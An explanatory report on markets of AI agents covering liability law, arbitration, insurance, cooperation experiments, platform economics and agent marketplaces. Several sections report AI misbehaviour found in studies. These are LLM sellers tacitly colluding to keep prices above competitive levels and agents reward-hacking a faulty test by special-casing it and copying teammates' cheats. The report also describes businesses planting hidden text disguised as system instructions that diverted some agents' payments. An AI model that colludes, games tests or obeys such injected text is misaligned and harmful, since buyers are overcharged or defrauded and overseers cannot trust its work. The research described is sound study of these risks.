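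Even when the principal is known, the two sides may disagree about what their agents agreed to. Fisher and McCormack note that agents often treat the payment as the whole agreement and don't specify warranties or what happens if the work is late. If each agent keeps its own record of the terms, nobody can tell which is correct. Fisher and McCormack propose storing the parties, the terms and the governing law on a blockchain that neither side controls.

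### Who pays for harm

Contract law matters most when the only loss is money, because US courts generally do not let a buyer recover a purely financial loss through a claim for negligence or a defective product. The accounting firm would therefore sue for breach of contract. This limit generally does not apply if an agent injures someone or damages property. Since January 2026, a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm on its own.

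The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation from the manufacturer for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that it was careless. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they may be able to claim from an importer or, in some cases, an online platform, but an agent-centric market may have neither. The directive also does not cover businesses' losses, so it would not help the accounting firm. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025.

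Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that markets need legal institutions that do not yet exist for agents. They point out that even human identity is partly a legal invention. The Qin state in ancient China imposed surnames to collect taxes, and Athenians had to be registered citizens to own land or enforce a contract in court. Companies today must register before they can use the courts, which is one reason others are willing to deal with them.

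One option is to register every agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for everything it does. This gives victims someone to sue, but it may be unfair to owners, since the law rarely holds people responsible for things they could neither foresee nor prevent. An owner who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may have little idea how it will try. Strict responsibility would also affect AI developers, because owners would presumably pay more for agents they can control.

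*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a version of this that keeps owners' names private. A registrar knows who is responsible for each agent, and other traders can verify that someone is responsible without learning who. Software also checks that each action is within the agent's legal authority before the agent takes it. A victim would presumably need the registrar to reveal the owner's name, which would give the registrar a good deal of power.

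Hadfield and Koh's other option is to make agents legal persons, like corporations. Legal scholars have discussed this since at least 1992, when Lawrence Solum published an article on it (cited in *Governing AI Agents*, 2025). An agent could then sue and be sued, but it would need assets in its own name for a court to seize. Otherwise an owner could give a risky agent $10 and withdraw its profits, leaving nothing for the people it harmed to recover. Requiring agents to hold a minimum amount of assets would work much like requiring a stake, except that a court would decide when an agent loses them, instead of the evaluator.

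Courts and registries would also have to decide how long to keep records of misconduct. Long records help traders avoid cheats, but they can also lead traders to give all their business to a few old agents, and can ruin an agent that broke a contract by accident. Hadfield and Koh suggest that some work, such as law or finance, may need licensed agents, and that regulators might restrict certain agents to approved platforms. Those agents would be safer to deal with, but there would no longer be an open market for their work.

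### Arbitration and insurance

In arbitration, the parties agree in advance that a private judge will settle any dispute. This suits agents that trade across borders, because courts in more than 170 countries will enforce an arbitrator's award under a 1958 treaty, the New York Convention. The winner can therefore seize the loser's property, which was not possible under the law merchant. Fisher and McCormack think arbitration bodies could extend their existing rules to disputes between agents. They have an interest in this, since McCormack heads the American Arbitration Association and Fisher heads Integra Ledger, a company that works on digital identity and records.

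The fees for ordinary arbitration would far exceed the value of a $100 job, but AI could lower them. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in writing, with a human reviewing its decisions. Even with lower fees, the winner can collect only if the ruling is against someone whose property a court can reach.

Insurance can pay a victim without a long dispute about fault. A seller can buy cover for harm its agent causes, and some start-ups now test agents and insure those that pass. Older insurers are more cautious, and since January 2026 US insurers have been able to add standard clauses excluding harm from generative AI to business liability policies.

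One reason for caution is that many agents run on the same model and could fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. It expects to pay about $1 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will almost never pay more than $2.5 million in a year. If all the agents share a flaw that makes them fail at the same time, the average is unchanged, but about once in a hundred years the insurer owes $100 million at once. It therefore has to hold much more money in reserve, which raises premiums.

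### When nobody can find the principal

Most of these arrangements do not work when an agent's owner is unknown. A court has no defendant, an arbitrator has no one to name in an award, and AgentCity has no owner to penalize. No insurer will sell liability cover to an unidentified seller. Fisher and McCormack observe that the payment method can determine whether the owner is identifiable. An agent that pays through a company such as Stripe is subject to that company's identity checks, while one that pays from an ordinary crypto wallet may leave its victim with "no person, no entity, no jurisdiction, and no recourse".

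Buyers can still insure themselves. A policy can pay the accounting firm when a seller cheats it, even if nobody can find the seller. But the insurer cannot recover its money from a seller nobody can find, so it would probably charge a high premium for deals with unknown agents or refuse to cover them.

Legal action can also target companies that handle the money. Circle, whose stablecoin most x402 payments use, can freeze the tokens in a wallet. The crypto exchange LCX lost nearly $8 million to unknown hackers, and in 2022 a New York court let it serve them legal papers by sending a token to a wallet that held some of the money. LCX also obtained a freeze on about $1.3 million of the stablecoin. Such legal action takes lawyers and time, and an agent can move $100 within seconds of receiving it. For a loss that small, the firm can realistically count only on money it has kept in escrow or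 the agent has staked.

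## What experiments show about cooperation among AI agents

Courts can do little about small losses, so these markets depend heavily on agents dealing honestly. Researchers have tested whether they do by having AI models play games for points, with and without arrangements such as repeat business, public records and binding contracts. Some of these arrangements promote cooperation far better than others. Agents can also cooperate in ways that harm everyone else, for instance by keeping prices high.

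### Four games and six models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the main arrangements using the same models and four games. In each game, players who pursue only their own scores end up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

| Game | What the players decide |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Whether to be honest or cheat, with the same scores as in the invoice job |
| Traveler's dilemma | Two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, both sellers get the lower one, plus $2 for the cheaper seller and minus $2 for the other |
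| Trust game | An investor decides whether to add $4 to a $1 investment. A manager turns every dollar into four and decides whether to share the money equally or keep it |
| Public goods game | Three players each decide whether to put $1 into a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally |

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, only one of which reasoned before answering. They told each model to maximise its own points, and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

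When meetings were repeated, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. When reputation was tested, players got new partners each round and saw each partner's last three rounds. A fuller form of reputation also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved with others. When mediators or contracts (described earlier) were tested, each model proposed one, the players voted, and each player then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

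The table shows average scores on a scale where 0 is what the players would earn if everyone cheated and 1 is what they would earn if everyone cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, players earn 1 point each if everyone cheats and 2 if everyone cooperates, so a score of 0.59 means an average of 1.59 points. The last column shows the scores when models that earn more spread at the expense of the others.

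| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated meetings | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no arrangement in place, nearly every model cheated nearly every time, whether or not it reasoned first. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, which cooperated about half the time in every game but the public goods game.

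### Cooperation is possible under each arrangement

Tewolde and colleagues also proved that full cooperation in these games can be an equilibrium under each of four mechanisms: contracts, mediators, repeated meetings and the fuller form of reputation. In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing only its own behaviour. For repeated meetings and reputation, the chance of another round must be high enough.

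As in the earlier case of two agents that keep meeting, the proof relies on the threat that cheating will be answered with cheating. The 80% chance of another round is well above the 50% that such agents need in the prisoner's dilemma. For the thinner form of reputation, Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which players may have no reason to carry out their threats. A likely difficulty is that a record of a seller cheating its last partner does not show whether the seller was punishing a known cheat.

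The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Universal cheating is still an equilibrium under every arrangement, so the outcome depends on what the models expect one another to do and how well they understand the rules.

Early cheating damaged the models' reputations. In the first round of the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game, every model except Gemini cheated between 50% and 100% of the time. Later partners saw this, and when a partner had just cheated someone else, models cheated it 80% to 100% of the time. Good behaviour brought little benefit, because models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. The models mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of their explanations.

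The record with more information scored lower than the one with less, although the gap is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures. Models also tended to cooperate more when they saw fewer past rounds. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories badly.

Mediators and contracts were easier because the whole group often needed only one good proposal. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as cheating, whatever the others did. Under such a contract, a player doesn't have to guess what the others will do. Mediators scored lower than contracts partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to use the mediator the group had chosen.

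Contracts can also divide the gains unequally. The non-reasoning Gemini model scored 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under this arrangement. An accounting firm whose agent negotiates badly might get a working program but lose much of the benefit to the seller.

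Both arrangements also need an enforcer. In the experiment, software made the mediator's moves, identified cheaters and transferred the points. Contracts therefore scored 0.80 in a market where enforcement, the hardest problem, was already solved. On an open network, someone would still have to judge whether the invoice program works. Repeated meetings and reputation do not require anyone to enforce a deal, but in the experiment they too relied on the software, which supplied accurate records and names that no player could drop.

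### What happens when owners switch models

Owners are likely to replace agents that earn little. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal numbers of all six models. At each of 1,000 steps, they increased the share of models that earned more than the others and reduced the share of those that earned less.

Without repeated meetings, mediators or contracts, selection by score reduced cooperation. GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, lost points to models that cheated and disappeared, and the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With any of those arrangements, the same selection raised the average to nearly 1. Models that cheated or failed to use a good proposal missed out on gains that the others shared. As they became rarer, the remaining models met more partners willing to cooperate. Some models had done well only by exploiting weaker ones. In the public goods game with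 contracts, for example, Qwen3-30B fell from second-best earner to second-worst.

This result is encouraging because it requires no goodwill from owners, who only have to choose the model that earns them most. It is especially so for repeated meetings, which need no enforcer. But the simulated cheats could not start again under a new name. In a market where they can, theft may remain profitable, and owners choosing by earnings could favour models that are good at it. Tewolde and colleagues could not run this test for reputation because their method needs scores for fixed groups of players, and players in the reputation games kept changing partners.

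### Where reputation worked better

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) obtained much better results by letting agents gossip. In their main game, one agent decides whether to accept a loss to give another a larger benefit. The two never meet again, so the receiver cannot return the favour, but it posts a public message about the giver in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

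Suppose a favour costs the giver $1 and is worth $5 to the receiver. If agents help only those with good reports, an agent that refuses saves $1 now and loses $5 when it next needs help. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium if a dollar next round is worth at least 20 cents today. In general, the threshold is the favour's cost divided by its benefit.

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models. Without gossip, six never cooperated and the other two did so 8% and 36% of the time. With gossip, the models' cooperation rates ranged from 60% to 100%. When the game had a known last round, reasoning models mostly did not cooperate even with gossip, as backward induction predicts. Some ordinary chat models still cooperated, against their own interests.

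Gossip also remained useful when some agents lied. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the liars, because they compared the messages with their own experience.

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini. The agents formed opinions of one another, shared them and chose whom to keep dealing with. They played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and made investments that depended on the other side keeping its word. The table shows how often they cooperated at the end.

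| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation, no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, no reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Removing gossip made little difference, so the agents seem to have relied mainly on their own experience. This makes the result more like cooperation through repeated meetings than through a public rating system. In the energy-saving game, where Ren and colleagues measured the tone of gossip, about 90% of it was positive. If agents mostly praise each other, gossip would be a poor way to warn buyers about a cheat.

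These studies differ from CoopEval in several ways that could explain the higher cooperation.

| | Tewolde and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | Assigned at random | Assigned at random, never the same twice | Agents can choose partners and cut ties |
| What agents know | A bare record of recent rounds | Written judgments of past behaviour | Their own opinions and gossip |
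| Models | Six different models together | One model per group | One model, with some agents told to favour the common good |

Written judgments seem to matter. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless they also told the agents what the numbers meant, and even then several models did worse. An agent that reads "refused to help an agent with a good name" learns both what happened and how to treat the offender. The models in CoopEval had to work that out from a list of moves. They also had to deal with unfamiliar models, some of which damaged their own records by cheating at the start.

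In Ren and colleagues' study, the agents instructed to cooperate were partners the others could trust, and cutting ties protected agents from cheats. A purchasing agent can also refuse to deal with a bad seller, but it cannot count on some sellers having owners generous enough to tell them to cooperate. No study has varied all these features separately, so it is hard to say which matters most.

None of the three studies let agents reset their identities for free or included large numbers of Sybil identities. Two liars in a small group are much easier to spot than the groups of linked reviewers on ERC-8004. The experiments therefore suggest that AI agents can make good use of accurate reputations, but they leave open how to keep reputations accurate.

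### Similar groups, different individuals

Economists have decades of experiments on human traders, which would be useful for studying AI agents if the agents behaved like people. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, tested whether they do by repeating a large human experiment with LLM agents. Each player had a fixed place in a network and chose each round whether to cooperate with all their neighbours or cheat them all. Two neighbours who cooperated earned 7 points each. A player who cheated a cooperator earned 10, and the cooperator earned nothing. If both cheated, neither earned anything.

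Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried nine models in these roles, and their levels of cooperation varied widely. A version of Llama 4 matched people's behaviour most closely. Like the people, its agents cooperated less after the first few rounds and then settled at a fairly steady level. In a grid where everyone had four neighbours, people cooperated 37% of the time on average and the agents 29%.

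Cooperation rates varied much less among individual agents than among people, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points compared with 17. The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random made some of the fluctuations more like those of humans, but did not correct these responses. The similarity in group averages is also less impressive because Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose the best-fitting of nine models.

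A market of AI agents could therefore have the same overall rate of cheating as a human market and still need different safeguards. If agents built on one model behave alike, a change in circumstances that tempts one to cheat may tempt all the others at the same time. Such a market might also have few of the unusually conscientious participants that some rating systems rely on to report or punish cheats.

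### When sellers cooperate against buyers

Cooperation among sellers can hurt buyers. Suppose ten coding agents can each write the invoice program for $80, and all of them quote $150. Whichever offer the purchasing agent accepts, the program works and the seller keeps its promises, but the accounting firm pays far more than it would if the sellers competed.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that AI agents can keep prices high without exchanging messages. Two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for rival products over 300 periods. Each saw the other's past prices and its own sales and profit. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention coordination or retaliation. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. At the competitive level, neither seller could earn more that period by changing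 only its own price. Fish and colleagues found similar results with GPT-5.2.

Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions had a large effect on prices and profits. Agents that were told once more to focus on long-run profit earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have. Agents charged less when they were reminded that a lower price usually sells more, but their prices were still above the competitive level. An owner could therefore cause high prices with an instruction that looks innocent.

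Avoiding price wars was part of the reason the agents set high prices. Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the experiment, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and found that the agent then set higher prices. On average, the agents also answered a rival's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several periods, much like the retaliation that keeps two repeat traders honest. Repeat dealings, patience and good information about others' behaviour can help sellers keep their promises to buyers, but also help them keep prices high.

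In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five sellers running on GPT-4.1 could send messages. They valued each lot of metal at $80 and five buyers valued it at $100, so the competitive price was $90.

| Conditions | Average price |
|---|---|
| Sellers cannot send messages | $87.71 |
| Sellers can send messages | $90.52 |
| Messages, with an AI overseer watching for collusion | $86.24 |
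| Messages, with pressure from the boss for higher prices | $96.26 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 |

Messages led sellers to coordinate more and ask for higher prices, although the difference in actual sale prices could be due to chance. The overseer helped when sellers were under no other pressure. When a message from the chief executive threatened to shut down agents with poor profit margins, a warning that colluding sellers would lose their licences made almost no difference. A public rule against collusion may therefore not outweigh an owner's private instructions.

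### How easily competition breaks collusion

Newer experiments test more realistic markets, with more sellers and different kinds of agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and found that collusion often weakened in such markets.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
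| Two patient agents with unequal data on past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

An open market with hundreds of sellers might therefore be safe, although one owner may secretly be listed as five sellers on an open register and can then set all five prices without any collusion between agents.

Having several real competitors is not always enough to keep prices down either. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in a similar market and measured what share of a monopoly's extra profit they captured. Four copies of a small Claude model captured 79%, four Gemini models 72% and four DeepSeek models 24%. Four GPT models captured none, because they raised their prices so far that they lost customers. Keppo and colleagues' results for four and five sellers may therefore reflect DeepSeek's behavior as much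 as the effects of competition in general.

These high prices held even though a seller could earn much more in the short term by undercutting the others. If three sellers charge the monopoly price of 2.05 and the fourth drops to 1.50, the fourth seller's profit for that period rises from 0.20 to 0.34. Mixing models did not reliably help buyers. On average, markets with two models were about as collusive as markets with one, and only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In mixed markets, Gemini opened at the highest price but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took some of its customers. The seller that profits most from high prices may not be the one that raised them, which makes it harder to decide whom to hold responsible.

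Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) showed in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the outcome also depends on how an owner uses the model. They studied sellers of identical goods whose customers all buy from the cheapest, so competition should push prices close to cost. Agents that set a new price every period, after seeing the full history of rivals' prices, could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of past results and updated their pricing plan every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices when they faced one another. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examines only the model and its instructions could miss the cause of high prices.

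### Cheating spreads between agents

Agents that work together can also learn to cheat from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed this test, or report the fault. Agents cheated if they broke their instructions by writing code to recognise the test and return the wrong answer it expected.

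When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

Rejecting cheats only partly prevented other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the rejected work cheated too. Every correct program failed the faulty test, so agents could still learn a way to pass from a rejected cheat. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%.

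Warnings worked best before anyone had accepted the cheat. After a teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the earlier cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when the record showed that it had been.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing was marked as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating grew from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not always spread.

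Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so this ranking may not hold for other tasks. The agents were teammates on programming problems, and nobody has shown that competing sellers would copy one another as readily.

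Still, the invoice job could create much the same temptation. Suppose the firm pays $100 for any program that converts 200 sample invoices correctly, but the expected total for one sample is wrong. A program that converted every invoice correctly would fail the test, while one written to recognise that invoice and return the wrong total would pass. If sellers could see each other's accepted programs, the trick might spread quickly. If an escrow contract published only a digital fingerprint of each program, sellers would see that somebody had been paid, but not how the program worked.

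### Who would notice?

A buyer eventually finds out if a program is broken, but it may never learn that it overpaid, because it sees only the quotes it receives and not the sellers' costs. High prices can even be a good sign, because Klein and Leffler argue that honest sellers need a profit they would lose by cheating. If several coding agents charge $20 above cost, the purchasing agent cannot easily tell whether it is paying for honesty or for a lack of competition.

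On a public blockchain, researchers could compare prices across thousands of sales, as Xiong and colleagues did with ratings. They would still have to estimate costs and work out which sellers share an owner. Competition authorities could demand private records from companies they can find, but Lee notes that antitrust law generally requires an agreement. Fish and colleagues' agents never made one, and they exchanged no messages for an overseer to read.

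A platform could reward sellers that charge less by adjusting how prominently it shows products based on their price, an approach studied in research that Keppo and colleagues mention. In an agent-centric market, a directory could do the same, but only for buyers that choose to use it. Platforms can also work against buyers. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, without explicit agreement.

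Telling agents not to collude may achieve little. Lee reports an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which such an instruction did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. Enforcement again requires someone with the power to punish sellers.

Buyers could protect themselves to some extent by asking for private quotes, so that sellers cannot see and respond to one another's prices. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that this might help, although they tested unequal access to price data, not a market where every price is secret. But private quotes would also make it harder for outsiders to spot high prices across the market.

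Guarding against the spread of cheating is easier one job at a time. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. The accounting firm could keep 50 of its 200 sample invoices secret and publish a digital fingerprint of them before the work starts. After the deadline, it would reveal the invoices, and the coding agent could use the fingerprint to check that the firm had not changed them.

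This would protect the firm but would not warn anyone else that a trick was spreading. Public warnings could, but they would have the same problems as ratings. Somebody would have to compare failures across many buyers to find out which warnings were true.

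## Whether platforms disappear or return in another form

If most buyers relied on one service to compare warnings about sellers, that service would have some of a platform's power. Some economists still expect agents to weaken platforms, because agents can cheaply do much of the work that platforms charge for.

### The argument from Coase

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase asked why companies employ people when they could buy each piece of work on the market. He answered that using a market is itself expensive, because a buyer has to find out prices, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. A company that hires a programmer for a year avoids repeating these steps for every small program. Intermediaries such as travel agents and freelance platforms similarly save money by searching once for many customers.

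Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents could do these tasks at very low cost. An agent can read every review, ask hundreds of sellers for quotes at once and go on bargaining for weeks, because its time costs almost nothing. They expect agents to catch on first where people already pay human brokers, or where large platforms grew up to match strangers, such as Upwork, Zillow and Airbnb. (One of the five economists, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, though the chapter says that the views are the economists' own.)

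The invoice job shows the limits of this argument. Suppose an employee of the accounting firm would need three hours, worth $120, to find and compare ten coding agents. A platform that does this for a $10 fee is a bargain. If a purchasing agent can do it for $1, most of the platform's fee pays for protection against cheats. Suppose also that strangers on the open market take the $100 and deliver useless work one time in five, while on the platform the firm loses its money one time in fifty. The average cost of searching and losses on the open market is then $21, compared with $12 for fees and losses on the platform. The firm has no reason to leave the platform until its risk on the open market falls below 11%.

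Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make enforcement and identity checks cheap too. That seems right for some tasks, such as watching a deadline or running a test on 200 invoices, which an agent can do for almost nothing. But an agent still can't find out who owns an anonymous seller or get money back from one.

Easier communication also creates more work for recipients. Each job seeker gains by having an agent send another tailored application, but employers then have to sort through a huge number of them. Purchasing agents could do the same to sellers by requesting thousands of detailed quotes they will never accept. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for such actions. They also note that many economists once thought the internet would eliminate price differences between shops, which mostly did not happen. Sellers may get better at hiding their prices as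 agents get better at finding them.

### Whose agent does the shopping?

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between "bring-your-own" agents, which work for the user across many sites, and "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers. If the accounting firm hires through Upwork, it could send its own purchasing agent to the site or use one that Upwork supplies.

Upwork's agent would be easy to set up and might see data that outsiders cannot, such as how often a seller misses deadlines. But it would probably not mention a cheaper seller on another site, and it might favour the sellers that earn Upwork the most. The firm's own agent could compare every site and would keep what it had learned about the firm's needs when it moved between them. But it might have slower or more limited access to each site, and the firm would have to pay for it.

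An outside agent saves a platform the cost of running its own, but it also deprives the platform of customer information and the chance to steer purchases, and it makes customers less dependent on the site. A platform may therefore allow outside agents only under conditions it sets.

"Bring-your-own" is also a slightly misleading name, since most people will get their agent from a company instead of building one. The agent might be free with advertising or bundled with a phone, and the company could then steer purchases much as a platform does.

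### A simulated market of restaurants

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly from Microsoft, tested what agents do when they handle both sides of a market. In the larger version, agents for 100 fictional customers dealt with agents for 300 fictional businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music. An order was worth twice the average price of the items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. For example, if flautas cost $11 on average, a customer who wants them with live music gains $11 by paying $11 at a restaurant that has it, but loses $9 by paying $9 at one that doesn't. The agents could not see everything in a listing, so they had to ask the businesses about prices and extras before ordering.

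The agents' results depended heavily on how they found businesses. When the software gave them the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest total gain possible. The leading models did worse when agents wrote their own queries for a keyword search, but still better than a buyer who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignores the extras.

When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many appeared in the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results. These findings count against the simplest version of the Coasean argument, in which agents examine every option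 and nobody needs a platform to narrow the list. These agents benefited more from a good search service than from a long list, and whoever runs that service decides which sellers they consider.

The agents were also too quick to accept an offer. Depending on the model and the market, they took the first one they received 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage over answering later, although GPT-4.1, when hiring contractors, chose the first offer 4.5 times as often as the third (60% against 13.3%). If all the offers were equally good, the customer lost nothing by taking the first. But an agent that always does so will miss better offers that arrive later, and sellers will spend money on answering quickly that they could have spent on better work. A platform could prevent this by collecting offers and releasing them together.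 A purchasing agent could get much the same result by waiting until a deadline to decide.

Some businesses tried to manipulate the agents through their descriptions. They invented awards and customer reviews, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or hid text made to look like system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and hidden instructions often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business. A platform can delete such a listing, whereas in an open directory each buyer depends on its own agent to detect the manipulation.

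All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well search more thoroughly and wait for better offers. A more lasting limitation is that registration, search, messages and payments all went through one central server, although any agent could contact any other. There were no ratings or refunds, and agents did not learn from earlier deals. The experiment therefore tested whether agents can find and bargain with each other, the activities whose costs they will reduce according to Coase's argument, but left out most of what makes strangers hard to trust.

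### Selling to colleagues

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted offers and haggled on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The employees met to hand over the goods.

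Those 186 deals came from a market in which every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. At the same time, Anthropic ran three other versions of the market whose deals did not count. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Anthropic compared the prices of 161 items that sold in at least two of the four versions. On average, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it. The average price was $20.05. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

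People represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, did not seem to notice their disadvantage, and customers who can't tell that they are losing money have no reason to switch agents. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and saw both sets of results without knowing which model was which. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and eleven preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily arise by chance. The results were hard to compare because the two agents often came back with different goods, and few people know what a used bicycle would have fetched with a better negotiator.

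Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference after adjusting for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. In Erlei and Meub's car-repair market, by contrast, sellers' instructions mattered most. Those instructions changed what the sellers were trying to achieve, whereas telling an agent to bargain hard changed only how it pursued its goal. If the choice of model matters more than anything a user can tell it, companies with the best models will have considerable power over people who want good terms.

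Project Deal is also only weak evidence that agents can do without a platform. Anthropic recruited the volunteers, ran the market, supplied every agent and settled the accounts. The traders were colleagues who would see each other again at work, so hardly any of them would steal something as minor as a bag of ping-pong balls.

### Who holds the agents on the open register

A public register is supposed to prevent any one company from becoming the central platform. Xiong and colleagues measured how evenly the identities on ERC-8004 were spread among blockchain wallets up to May 2026. The Gini coefficient in the table is 0 if every wallet holds the same number of identities and close to 1 if a single wallet holds nearly all of them.

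| | Ethereum | Base | BNB Smart Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 54.9% | 12.1% |
| Held by the top 10% of wallets | over 70% | over 70% | 22.1% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.733 | 0.708 | 0.133 |

Much of the apparent concentration of agents among a few large owners on Ethereum and Base may be due to services that register agents on behalf of their users. Six such services that Xiong and colleagues could identify received about 18% of all registrations on Base. Nookplot, the largest, passed on nearly all of its identities, but others keep theirs. Olas holds 605 in a shared contract, each linked to a separate service, and UniAgent holds 1,243. Registering or holding these identities does not mean that the companies run the agents.

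A company can still have some control over an agent whose identity is held in the company's contract, because the agent depends on what that contract allows. The agent's owner may find it as hard to take its ratings elsewhere as a seller does when leaving eBay.

One owner can use many wallets, so the even spread on BNB Smart Chain doesn't prove independence either. A large holding may also bring no business, because most registered agents on all three blockchains offer no service. The share of paying customers who rely on a single directory, score or payment method would be better evidence of a new centre. x402 payments already depend heavily on a blockchain that Coinbase incubated and a stablecoin that Circle can freeze.

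### Can a platform keep other people's agents out?

Established platforms also have the advantage that most customers and sellers already use them. If platforms can exclude outside agents, those agents will have far fewer people to trade with. Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity is the main test so far of whether platforms can do this.

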